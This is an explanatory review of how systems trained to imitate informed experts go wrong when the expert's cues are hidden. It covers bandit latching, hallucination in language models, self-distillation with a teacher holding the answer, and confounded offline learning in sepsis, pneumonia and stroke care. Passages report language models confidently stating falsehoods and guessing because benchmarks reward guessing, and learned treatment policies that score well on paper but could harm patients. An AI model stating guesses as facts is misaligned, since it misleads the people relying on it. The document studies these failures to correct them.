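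(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 33%

| Probability that arm 3 is correct | Before the pull | After a payout | After no payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the expert term | 20% | 82% | 33% |
| Without the expert term | 20% | 43% | 8% |

With the expert term, a failed pull makes the system more likely to pull the same arm again. For example, pulling arm 3 multiplies its odds against any other arm by 6, and the failure divides them by only 3, so the odds double. Repeating an early action like this is called *latching*. Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs of 20 pulls for each formula, with arm 1 as the best arm. With the first formula, the system settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of those, it pulled arm 3 on 19 of the 20 turns, although only five of those pulls succeeded. With the second formula, it was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end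 of all three runs.

Swamy and colleagues varied the expert's error rate and the signal's error rate and ran 100 trials of each combination. After 2,000 pulls, the on-policy system matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The off-policy system matched the expert for some combinations and failed for others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random on the first turn and kept pulling it, so it was right in one episode in five.

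The boundary is sharp because the beliefs drift towards whatever arm the system is already pulling when the ratio for a pull is larger than the ratio for its result, and towards the correct arm when it is smaller. A more reliable expert makes the problem worse. If the expert is right 60% of the time, the ratio for a pull is 6, and the signal has to be wrong less than one time in seven for the clone to recover. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the ratio is 36, and the signal has to be wrong less than one time in 37. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that the clone coped with a wider range of signal errors when the expert made more mistakes.

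Several teams have also reported that their cloned driving systems repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration command. In those systems too, the driver knew more than the sensors recorded, and the history included past commands. However, repetition in real driving has other causes. Drivers usually keep doing what they did a moment ago, so a clone that merely copies the last command scores well in training.

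### Why practice helps and more demonstrations do not

More demonstrations would not fix the clone's errors, because its predictions about experts are already right. They would only make its estimate of P(next action | past actions, results) more precise, and an expert chose every past action in that data. When the system chooses the actions itself, it needs P(next action | do(past actions), results), which doesn't treat those actions as evidence of what an expert knew.

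Ortega and colleagues explain why a developer cannot rearrange the records to obtain it. Suppose the developer takes a recorded episode and lets the system choose its own first action. If the system's choice differs from the expert's, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The developer could switch to another recording that begins with the system's choice, but the expert in that recording may have been responding to a different cue. In the prize-or-frog records, switching from an episode in which the expert opens box 1 to one in which the expert opens box 2 also moves the prize to box 2. The system would still never come across a frog, even if the dataset contained every sequence that could occur with an expert.

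When the system practices in the environment without knowing the cue, its choices across many episodes contain no information about the cue beyond what earlier results already revealed. A system trained on such histories therefore has no reason to treat its own choices as evidence about the cue.

The system still needs to learn what the right action would have been. In the *counterfactual teaching* of Ortega and colleagues, the system predicts what the expert would do and then takes its own action. The expert, who knows the cue, reveals what they would have done at that point. The system's penalty depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, and the episode continues from the system's own action. DAgger, an older algorithm, also queries an expert in situations the system reaches, but it does so to stop small copying errors from accumulating, a problem that a system that copied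 perfectly would not have. When the cue is hidden from the system, the queries remain necessary however capable the system is and however much data it has.

If no expert is available to answer questions, the system can practise and adjust its behaviour until its episodes resemble the expert's, as GAIL does. Swamy and colleagues prove guarantees for both kinds of practice, measured by the average gap per step between expert and system as episodes become very long. For a system that learns from an expert's answers, this gap is at most ε × H, where ε is the error that remains late in the episode and H is the largest loss the expert can incur while recovering from one mistake. For a clone, the upper limit is the sum of its errors at every step, including the first few. They also show that in some problems the clone's gap is about that large, even though its error on the expert's records falls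 to zero over time.

These guarantees hold only under two conditions. First, the system must eventually be able to infer the cue from the history. It cannot do this in the bandit if the signal is wrong exactly half the time, or in any task where the cue changes at every step and leaves a trace for only one step, like the tail light in the motorway example. A general practitioner's decision to refer is often the only one in the episode, so there is no history to learn from. Second, mistakes must be recoverable. A wrong pull in the bandit wastes only that pull, but a child with meningitis whom the system sends home may not return in time. Because the guarantees concern a long-run average, they also do not limit the harm done by early mistakes.

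Swamy and colleagues also tested a simulated robot that has to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether the robot was running too fast or too slowly. Adding the last five steps of history lowered the cloned policy's average reward because the history included the policy's own past actions. DAgger's reward did not drop sharply with the same history. They trained each version only four times, but the direction of the effect agrees with the theory.

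### Repairs that do not need the expert

DAgger needs an expert who will answer questions throughout training, and GAIL can be unstable. The method of Vuorio and colleagues avoids both by learning what the cue does to the environment before copying anyone. It has three steps:

1. A policy that cannot see the cue explores the environment. One neural network learns to summarise each episode as an estimate of the cue, and a second learns to predict the next situation from the current situation, the action and that estimate. Since the explorer's actions don't depend on the cue, the estimate has to come from the actions' consequences.
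2. The first network estimates the cue for each of the expert's recorded episodes. A policy then learns to predict the expert's action from the situation and the estimate.
3. In use, the system updates its estimate after each result and acts as the expert would if the estimate were correct.

The first step uses *variational inference*, a technique for fitting an approximate probability distribution to something unobserved. The resulting estimate approximates the second bandit formula above, which has no expert term.

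Vuorio and colleagues first checked that ordinary cloning produces the error. They trained a neural network with memory on unlimited demonstrations from the five-armed bandit, and it closely followed the first formula, including the latching. Their own method converged to the second formula. They then used three simulated control tasks. In one, only the expert knew which engine each command fired; in another, the target speed; and in the third, the location of the goal. Their method clearly beat ordinary cloning in all three tasks. It matched DAgger in two and came close in the other. GAIL did worse than ordinary cloning in two of the three, despite its theoretical guarantee.

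The method assumes that the cue stays the same throughout an episode, but a car crosses many stretches of road, and there may be ice on only some of them. The system must also be able to explore, which is easy in a simulator but dangerous on a real motorway or hospital ward.

Vuorio and colleagues prove that exploration is unnecessary if each recorded episode is endless and visits every combination of situation and action over and over. An analyst can then estimate the expert's behaviour and the environment's responses separately for each episode, and compare new histories only with the estimated responses. This exception to the rule that demonstrations are not enough requires demonstrations that are long and varied, not just numerous, which an expert who always opens the right box would never supply.

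*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tests a simpler repair, which is to train the system further on its own attempts. In the paper's game, the player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code, flipping one switch per turn. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 moves. A model trained on their games can learn the first ten digits but must guess the rest. It also learns that the padlock opens once an expert has set the last five switches.

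After training on the experts' games, the mismatch between the model's predicted probability of the padlock opening and the true probability was 1.39. The model then played games itself, the ones in which it didn't find the code were labelled as failures, and it was trained further on those games. This reduced the mismatch to 0.18. The model's success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training gave it no information about the random digits. It still had to guess the code, but it now predicted much more accurately how likely its guesses were to open the padlock. The experts' games remained useful, since a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

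Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error in which the missing information is how well the player will play later. In their example, a player chooses hearts or diamonds in each of three rounds. Choosing diamonds every time always wins. Choosing hearts in the first round wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with hearts, because most of those who started with diamonds chose hearts later and lost. A model that copies the winners therefore starts with hearts two-thirds of the time, even though it would win every time it started with diamonds, because it would keep choosing them. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly training the model on its own winning games leads to the best strategy.

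### Writers who knew more than the model

Developers first train a language model to imitate people by predicting the next word in their writing, and people mostly write about things they know. A woman who writes that her brother was born on 14 May knows the date, and people who don't know a date rarely say so in writing. A model that has never encountered her brother's birth date still learns that sentences like hers end with a specific date.

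If h stands for what the writer knew and x for the text, the model learns

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) · P(h)

Sampling from this distribution gives the same results as drawing h at random and then writing what a person who had observed h would write. Ortega and colleagues point out the same equivalence for actions. The model guesses the date but writes the sentence around it as an informed person would. Such a model admits ignorance as often as the writers did, and that rate depends on what they didn't know rather than on what the model doesn't know. It would therefore also hedge too much on subjects where it has more information than they had.

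So far, this is the imitation gap again. Self-delusion begins when the model writes its next sentence. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that answers a question about a research paper and guesses that the author is Maxwell. The guess becomes part of the text that the model continues. In text written by people, a statement that Maxwell wrote a paper is good evidence that he did, so the model's later sentences are likely to build on the guess.

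Ortega and colleagues state the correction for a sequence of four words in which the user wrote the first and third and the model wrote the second. When the model predicts the fourth, it should use the first and third words as evidence of what the user knows, θ. It should leave out P(x₂ | θ, x₁), the probability that a person with knowledge θ would have written the second word. A model trained only to continue people's text includes this term. If such text is then used to train another model, the first model's guesses appear in the training data as if a person with that knowledge had written them.

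Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the prompt reveals most of what the writer knew, and large when the prompt is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more. Neither Ortega and colleagues nor Douglas and colleagues measured the effect in a full-scale language model. The padlock experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in a small network of the same general type, but it doesn't show how many of a chatbot's false statements the mechanism causes.

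### Statistical error and exam grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains confident falsehoods, or *hallucinations*, without referring to what writers privately knew. Its explanation covers both the initial training on text and the tests that developers use afterwards.

For the initial training, they compare writing true statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half the examples are valid statements and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

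error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays their ratio is tiny, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the share of training text that scores above the threshold with the share of the model's own output that does, and ordinary training pushes the difference towards zero. So if a model can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it will write false ones, even if its training text contains no errors at all. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid this, but it would match the training text badly.

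For facts that follow no pattern, a model's minimum error rate is roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with any chance of being right scores more on average than "I don't know". They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold and that the penalty for wrong answers match it. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points on average, so answering beats "I don't know" only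 when the chance is above 90%.

Although they use different terms, both accounts imply that a language model would still produce some falsehoods if every falsehood were removed from its training text. In the mathematical model that Kalai and colleagues use for birthdays, the writer of each training example either gives the correct answer or says "I don't know", and the minimum error rate counts only the questions that a writer answered. The language model's falsehoods thus come from fitting text by people who had the answers, as in the cloning argument.

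A birthday that appears ten times in the training text is easy to learn, so the minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues derive falls as facts recur. But repetition does not help when the right answer depends on the writer's circumstances, such as which restaurant's menu is in front of her. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out cases like this, such as when a user asks about phones and means landlines but gets an answer about mobiles. Their analysis also treats each response as a whole, so it does not address how one guess affects the sentences after it.

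In both accounts, the consequences of the model's own answers matter. Kalai and colleagues add that a wrong answer must score lower than "I don't know", a requirement the padlock game does not bring out. Training on labelled failures can teach a model how often its guesses are wrong, but without that penalty, a model trained to maximise its score will keep guessing even when its estimate of its own accuracy is perfect. Developers usually supply these consequences through automatic checks or human feedback, and the people who give feedback also have information that the model does not observe.

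### A teacher copy that has the answer

Since early 2026, many researchers have deliberately set up an informed expert and an uninformed learner inside a single language model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this method, called *on-policy self-distillation*, in mathematical reasoning. One copy of the model, the student, receives a problem and writes a solution. Another copy, the teacher, receives the same problem and a reference solution. At each point in the student's text, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), without writing any text itself. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method is appealing because it provides a detailed training signal at every token without the cost of a larger model.

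This closely resembles DAgger, with the reference solution as the hidden cue. The teacher responds to text that the student wrote, so the student gets practice in continuing from its own mistakes. That deals with self-delusion but not with the imitation gap, as Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) show in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. Let z be the problem and the text so far, r the reference and q the teacher's probabilities for the next token. They prove that the best the student can do is match the teacher's average over all the references that are possible given z:

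p*(next token | z) = Σ_r P(r | z) · q(next token | z, r)

The remaining mismatch equals I(A; R | Z = z), the *conditional mutual information*. It measures how much the teacher's next token reveals about the reference beyond what the problem and the text already reveal. In the prize-or-frog problem, a teacher who knows θ names the right box every time, and the student can best match the teacher by naming each box half the time. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics differs because the problem determines its solution. A sufficiently capable student could therefore work out what the teacher was given, and the gap would close.

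Researchers measured the teacher's advantage by cutting off the student's attempts at various points and letting the model continue with or without the reference solution. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Share of continuations that reach the correct answer | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, attempts that had failed | 77% | 37% |
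| 1.7 billion parameters, attempts that had succeeded | 99% | 95% |
| 4 billion parameters, attempts that had failed | 67% | 50% |
| 4 billion parameters, attempts that had succeeded | 99% | 97% |

For the smaller model, a solution to an unrelated problem brought the figure for failed attempts to only 32%, so the benefit comes from the content of the right solution. The final answer alone brought it to 61%, so some of the advantage comes from access to the result. The teacher's information advantage over the student is therefore largest on failed attempts, and about 70% of ordinary training takes place on attempts that never reach a correct answer.

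Hossain and colleagues responded by training only on attempts whose final answer was correct, and by giving the teacher another of the model's own attempts instead of a written solution. Averaged over three mathematics competitions, this raised scores by 3.6 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 3.8 for one with 4 billion and 3.2 for one with 8 billion. The ordinary method raised them by 3.05, 1.98 and 0.14 points, respectively.

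The decline with size is less certain than it appears from those three numbers. In a second comparison, the ordinary method trained on 12,800 problems and gained about 3.7 points at 4 billion parameters, almost as much as the new method, and about 2.2 points at 8 billion. Most of the scores also come from single training runs. Robert and Qader warn that changing one answer can shift the score on a thirty-question competition by more than three points. The evidence that the teacher's advantage lies in failed attempts is stronger than the evidence about how much avoiding them helps.

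Self-distillation can also harm models trained to reason at length before answering. Robert and Qader report relative losses of up to 17% for such models, which write words like "wait" and "maybe" when they reconsider a step. A teacher that has the answer gives these words low probability, so the student learns to omit them even though it still needs to reconsider. The averaging result helps explain this. Teachers with different solutions would each give high probability to a different next step, but all would give low probability to words of hesitation. A student that matches their average is uncertain about the next step but doesn't express that uncertainty, much like the language model that confidently stated a birthday.

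In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) question whether the hidden solution is responsible for the gains. Qwen3 models can answer with or without an extended reasoning stage. When the student practised without this stage and the teacher used it, average accuracy in later tests with reasoning rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. Accuracy still rose to 55.4% when Li and colleagues removed the solution from the teacher's input, so most of the improvement came from the difference in reasoning style. With teacher and student both in reasoning mode, accuracy fell to 50.7% and the answers became 18% longer. Across models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, they found modest gains in a few settings, and longer answers, slow decline or collapse in the others. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that, in their smallest model, the reasoning format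 accounted for 55% of the difference between teacher and student and the content of the solution for about 30%.

Robert and Qader use a rule from robotics to predict when the teacher's extra information will help. The information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will have in use, and harmful if the student has to assume or memorise it. For example, a driving system with only a camera can learn from one that was given the exact layout of the road, because the image shows most of that layout. They therefore rank the final answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher, followed by an outline of the steps, with feedback on errors among the safest. They say the evidence only partly supports this order. In one comparison they cite, the student scored 59.5 on a general knowledge test when the teacher had the final answer, 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, and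 71.3 when the teacher had hints for each step. However, the teacher in that comparison was a stronger model than the student, not a copy of it.

Training with an informed teacher worked well in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, by Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026). Their models handle customer requests and plan trips by calling software tools, and the teacher receives a record of what a stronger model did in the same task. Unlike ordinary self-distillation, their main method rewards the completion of the task as well as agreement with the teacher, and it trains the teacher alongside the student. The teacher is penalized for behavior to which the student assigns low probability, which discourages it from using its extra information in ways the student cannot follow. The method outperformed the usual approach of imitation followed by reinforcement learning,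 even when that approach had access to the stronger model's full reasoning.

The tasks probably helped as well, because a student with tools can look up much of what the teacher was given. For example, one record begins with a search for a customer's account number by email address. The number is useless for the next customer, but the student can run the same search with that customer's email address.

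## Learning which treatments work from incomplete records

A system that copies doctors also copies their mistakes. If the records include outcomes, a developer can try to do better by training a system to choose the treatments that led to the best results. Researchers call this *offline reinforcement learning* because the system learns only from past data and can't try treatments itself. It estimates the average reward R, such as survival, that follows each recorded action a in situation s, then picks the action with the highest estimate. When care involves several decisions, the estimate for each one includes the expected value of the situation it leads to, so an error about a late decision also distorts the estimates for earlier ones.

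This demands more of the record than cloning does. A clone only has to predict what doctors do, whereas the new system has to predict what would happen if it chose the action itself. An unrecorded cue u can make those two things very different. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the average outcome in the record with the average outcome of an intervention:

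E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

Only the last factor differs. The record shows how the treatment turned out for the kinds of patients who received it, but the system needs an estimate of how it would turn out for everyone in situation s.

### A good drug that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail and half are robust, and nobody records which is which. A drug helps both groups, but it helps the frail patients much more, and doctors give it mainly to them.

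| | Survival with the drug | Survival without it | Share whom doctors treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| Robust patients | 95% | 90% | 10% |

Nine in ten of the treated patients are therefore frail, and nine in ten of the untreated are robust. The record shows these survival rates:

- Treated: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635
- Untreated: 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.85

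The drug appears to lower survival by 21.5 percentage points, so the system stops giving it to anyone. Survival then falls to 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.65.

| Policy | Survival that the record predicts | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 85% | 65% |
| Treat a random half, as a clone would | 74.25% | 71.25% |
| Doctors' own practice | 74.25% | 74.25% |
| Treat everybody | 63.5% | 77.5% |

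The predictions rank the three policies that ignore frailty in the reverse of their true order, and more data would not help here either. The developer expects to beat the doctors by nearly 11 points but does more than 9 points worse. A clone would lose only 3 points because it would still treat as many patients as the doctors did.

If the hospital recorded frailty, the system could compare treated and untreated patients within each group. It would find that the drug helps both groups and would treat everyone, which is better than what the doctors do. Developers hope for gains like this when they train on outcomes, but without the frailty data, the system does worse than the doctors.

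Epidemiologists call this problem *confounding by indication*. The indication is the reason for giving a treatment, and it is often also a reason to expect a bad outcome. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) describes a likely example from a Korean stroke registry. Doctors prescribe anticoagulants to prevent strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause them. In the registry, patients with this condition who went home on anticoagulants had a recurrence rate about one percentage point higher than those who did not, even after statistical adjustment. But the treated patients had also had worse strokes, with an average severity score of 6.8 against 4.2, and the untreated group had only 527 patients. Rhee therefore warns against concluding that anticoagulants cause recurrences.

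The record can also make a treatment look better than it is. Suppose the doctors in the frailty example worried about side effects and treated 10% of the frail and 90% of the robust. The record would then show survival of 91.5% with the drug and 45% without it, a difference of 46.5 points. The true average benefit is 12.5 points in both cases. To tell whether a treatment looks better or worse than it is, an analyst needs to know something about how doctors chose which patients to treat, and the record often lacks that information.

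### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In a well-known case from the 1990s, a project in the United States set out to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the methods tested learned rules that people could read, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The data showed which patients had a history of asthma, which was the doctors' reason for acting, but did not record what the doctors did.

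Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why a model predicted that asthma patients with pneumonia were low-risk. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. If a hospital had sent them home because of the prediction, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

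Caruana and colleagues analyse data on 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They list all 46 inputs, which include asthma, other diseases, age, vital signs, blood tests and X-ray findings. No input describes the care a patient received after arriving, such as admission to intensive care. Caruana (2017) later said in a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner, but the inputs don't include how long a patient waited before seeking help either.

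A model with these inputs estimates P(death | asthma) under the care hospitals were already giving. The project needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)). Recording which patients received intensive care would have exposed the problem, but it would have provided the missing estimate only if enough asthma patients had gone without that care. The better the doctors were at spotting patients in danger, the fewer asthma patients would have gone without it.

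The researchers never used their most accurate models, which were neural networks, on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern as well, and they could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs. But they had no way to find other patterns of the same kind, so they chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

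Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied a more accurate type of readable model to the same data. It adds up a separate risk curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. An expert can inspect, delete or redraw each curve. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers on the original project had not noticed the last two patterns.

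Readable models help, but they have limits. People questioned the asthma rule because it contradicts what doctors know, and a false pattern that sounded plausible would probably have gone unnoticed. The correct weight also can't be learned from the data, so an expert who redraws the curve has to supply it. The corrected model wouldn't score better on the usual accuracy tests either, because they compare predictions with deaths under existing care, and asthma patients really did die less often under that care.

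### The AI Clinician

The pneumonia models only predicted risk. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) describes the AI Clinician, a system that recommended treatment for intensive care patients with sepsis. Every four hours it recommended an amount of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

Its developers trained it in four steps:

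1. They summarised each patient's condition in four-hour blocks, using 48 variables, and grouped the blocks into 750 states.
2. They divided each of the two treatments into five dose levels, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
4. They gave a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and computed the policy with the highest expected reward.

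On a separate set of 79,073 admissions, the AI policy had an estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians. Survival scored +100 and death −100, so a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die. In that dataset, 16.4% of patients actually died in hospital. The paper therefore implied that the policy could roughly halve deaths from a condition for which, it noted, 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed.

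Nobody had treated a patient according to the policy, so its developers had to estimate its value from patients whom doctors had treated. They used *importance sampling*, which gives each patient's record the weight

w = Π π_AI(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

where the product runs over all the decisions in the record. A patient whose doctors did what the AI policy would have done counts for a lot, and one whose doctors did something else counts for almost nothing. The method is valid if the states contain everything that influenced both the doctors and the outcome. In the frailty example they don't. A policy of treating nobody gives weight only to untreated patients, who are mostly robust, and so receives a score of 85% when the truth is 65%.

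Something similar seems to have happened in the sepsis data. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in most of the 500 versions of the model built for the original paper, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the clinicians. They argued that the evaluation largely ignores the hardest cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts against the clinicians but hardly counts against a policy that would have done something different.

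The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explains the AI policy's score. Their policy gives vasopressors more often than the clinicians did, so it can't have scored higher by withholding drugs.

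That is a fair answer to one explanation of the high score, but it doesn't show that the score is right. Both sides accept that the method gave a high value to a policy that would leave patients in septic shock untreated. Patients whose care matched the AI policy could also have differed from the others in ways that the 750 states don't capture. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended action. In the other 237, clinicians rarely chose it, and a doctor who departs from usual practice may have a reason that isn't in the chart.

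Importance sampling also needs patients whose whole course of treatment resembles the new policy, and there may be very few of them. When Rhee checked the method on 44,894 stroke patients with only two decisions each, the estimate effectively depended on about 94 patients. The sepsis records have around 14 decisions per patient. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* warns that a policy of never treating critically ill patients could get a misleadingly high score, because doctors almost always treat such patients and their deaths would therefore receive almost no weight.

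The 2018 paper also cited as evidence that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The frailty example shows why this is weak evidence. If the system in that example recommends treating nobody, 85% of the patients whose care matches its advice survive, compared with 63.5% of the rest, yet following the advice would increase deaths. Developers still use this kind of evidence. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports on a more recent system, tested on the records of nearly 11,000 patients, and the main result is again lower mortality where care matched the recommendations.

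Some of the missing information was in the hospital's data but was lost when the developers summarised it in four-hour blocks. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses, who receives a vasopressor within minutes and then recovers, all inside one block. The average blood pressure for that block could look normal, and the system would then learn as if a doctor had given a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse and call it an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to model rapid changes.

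The two groups also argued about a single patient. Jeter and colleagues had built their own version of the system, using one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. They showed a case in which it recommended nothing for hours while the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one example proves little. They also noticed that the real clinicians had tolerated the low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose, and suggested that "external factors" probably explained it. They may well be right, but if the clinicians' choice depended on facts missing from the data, a system trained on thousands of such choices lacks those kinds of facts too, and nobody will look into each patient's circumstances to find them.

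The developers did try to exclude patients whose doctors and families had decided to stop treatment. After such a decision, doses are no longer meant to help the patient survive, so a system that learned from those patients could draw the wrong conclusions. The developers inferred these decisions from the data, excluding patients who had received vasopressors, were no longer receiving them at the end of the recording period and died within 24 hours. This exclusion addresses one known reason for an unusual dose. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a later review, says that systems of this type assume there is no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", and names clinicians' overall impression of a patient as something the records omit.

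Komorowski and colleagues said in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment and that they had meant it as a proof of concept. The critics showed that the published analysis could not establish that the policy was better than the clinicians, but they did not show that it was worse.

### A false gain from recorded severity

An apparent improvement can also be false when the relevant fact is in the record. Rhee trained a system on those 44,894 stroke patients to choose one of five regimens of clot-preventing drugs, two of which included a statin, or to give no clot-preventing drugs. The reward came mainly from a disability score three months later, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee evaluated the learned policy with *fitted Q-evaluation*, in which a separate model learns to predict the total reward that would follow if the policy made the decisions.

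With a standard reward, the policy beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got markedly worse within 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). That is still only about 6% of the smallest difference that Rhee thinks matters to a patient, which is one point on the disability scale, or 0.167 in these units.

Much of the variation in the reward reflected how ill patients were when they arrived. Rhee therefore trained another model to predict each patient's disability score from information unrelated to the treatment, which explained 70% of the variation. The adjusted reward is the difference between the actual score and the predicted one. After Rhee adjusted both the disability score and the penalty this way, the gain fell from +0.0101 to +0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is compatible with no gain.

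To find out which part of the reward was responsible, Rhee used a 2×2 design, which varies two features of the reward separately.

| Gain over the doctors | No penalty for early worsening | Unadjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted disability score | +0.0069 | +0.0101 |
| Adjusted disability score | +0.0033 | −0.0065 |

Adjusting the disability score lowered the gain by 0.0036 without the penalty and by 0.0166 with it, an average of 0.0101 (p = 0.001). Rhee describes the columns as an unadjusted and an adjusted penalty, but the reported effects match the four results above. Adjusting the penalty as well raised the bottom right figure from −0.0065 to the final +0.0025, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.279).

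The registry recorded the severity of each stroke, and the system had access to it. The bias came from recorded severity, through the reward, so a false gain does not by itself prove that a cue is missing. This is also why the E-value, a standard check for unrecorded confounders, did not detect a problem with the +0.0101 gain.

How severity produced the false gain is less clear. A prediction made from a patient's condition on arrival does not depend on who then treats the patient, so subtracting it should not change the gap between the policy's score and the doctors' score. Because the gap did change, either the evaluation was inaccurate or the different rewards led to different policies. The adjusted reward also dropped the standard reward's extra penalty for death and its bonus for near-complete recovery. The prediction used 743 pieces of information and the system only 421, so the adjustment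 may have removed some differences between patients that the system could not observe.

None of these possibilities makes the original result valid. In a similar comparison of one-year outcomes, the final reward included no such penalty or bonus, and the gain still fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could hide up to 27% of a real benefit, which is too little to explain the drop. There may also have been little room for improvement, since doctors were already giving anticoagulants to more than 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation. The study covers a single registry and has a single author, who works for a medical AI company, so other researchers still need to test whether the same thing happens elsewhere.

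### What would show harm in use

None of these cases shows that a patient came to harm. Nobody used the pneumonia networks to make admission decisions, the 2018 evaluation of the AI Clinician relied on past records, and Rhee built the stroke policy to study evaluation methods. Re-analysis can show that a claimed gain is unreliable, but to show harm, researchers need to compare patients whose care a system influenced with similar patients whose care it didn't, preferably after assigning them to the two groups at random.

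If a hospital followed the policy in the frailty example, the problem would soon be obvious. The developer would expect about 85 of the first 100 patients to survive, but only about 65 would, a difference far larger than chance variation of around 5. By then, about nine more of those patients would have died than under the doctors' own practice.

In practice, doctors can override the advice, which protects patients but also makes the system's fault harder to detect. Suppose they follow it for robust patients but still treat 90% of frail patients. Survival is then 74%, almost the same as the 74.25% without the system, and a trial would probably show no difference. If they instead followed the advice for half of the frail patients they would otherwise have treated, survival would fall to 69.5%. Researchers running a trial therefore need to record what the system advised, whether the doctor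 followed it, and what happened to the patient. Grove and Meehl's advice to override formulas only rarely would be dangerous here, because a formula that predicts outcomes accurately under existing care can still be wrong about what happens when care changes.

Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise care just to get better data. Doctors could not, for example, send asthma patients home for that purpose. But trials are routine when doctors don't know which of two accepted treatments is better. Komorowski and colleagues cite several that compared blood pressure targets in sepsis, and choosing a target is similar to the decisions the AI Clinician makes.

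The AI Clinician's developers have since run it in "shadow mode", showing patient data to off-duty intensive care clinicians, according to a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah. They then planned to run it in real time beside patients in four intensive care units. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) describes an observational study of 64 participants that was due to finish in June 2023, and lists its status as unknown. A study of that size is too small to detect a realistic change in mortality, though it could reveal technical faults or alarming recommendations.

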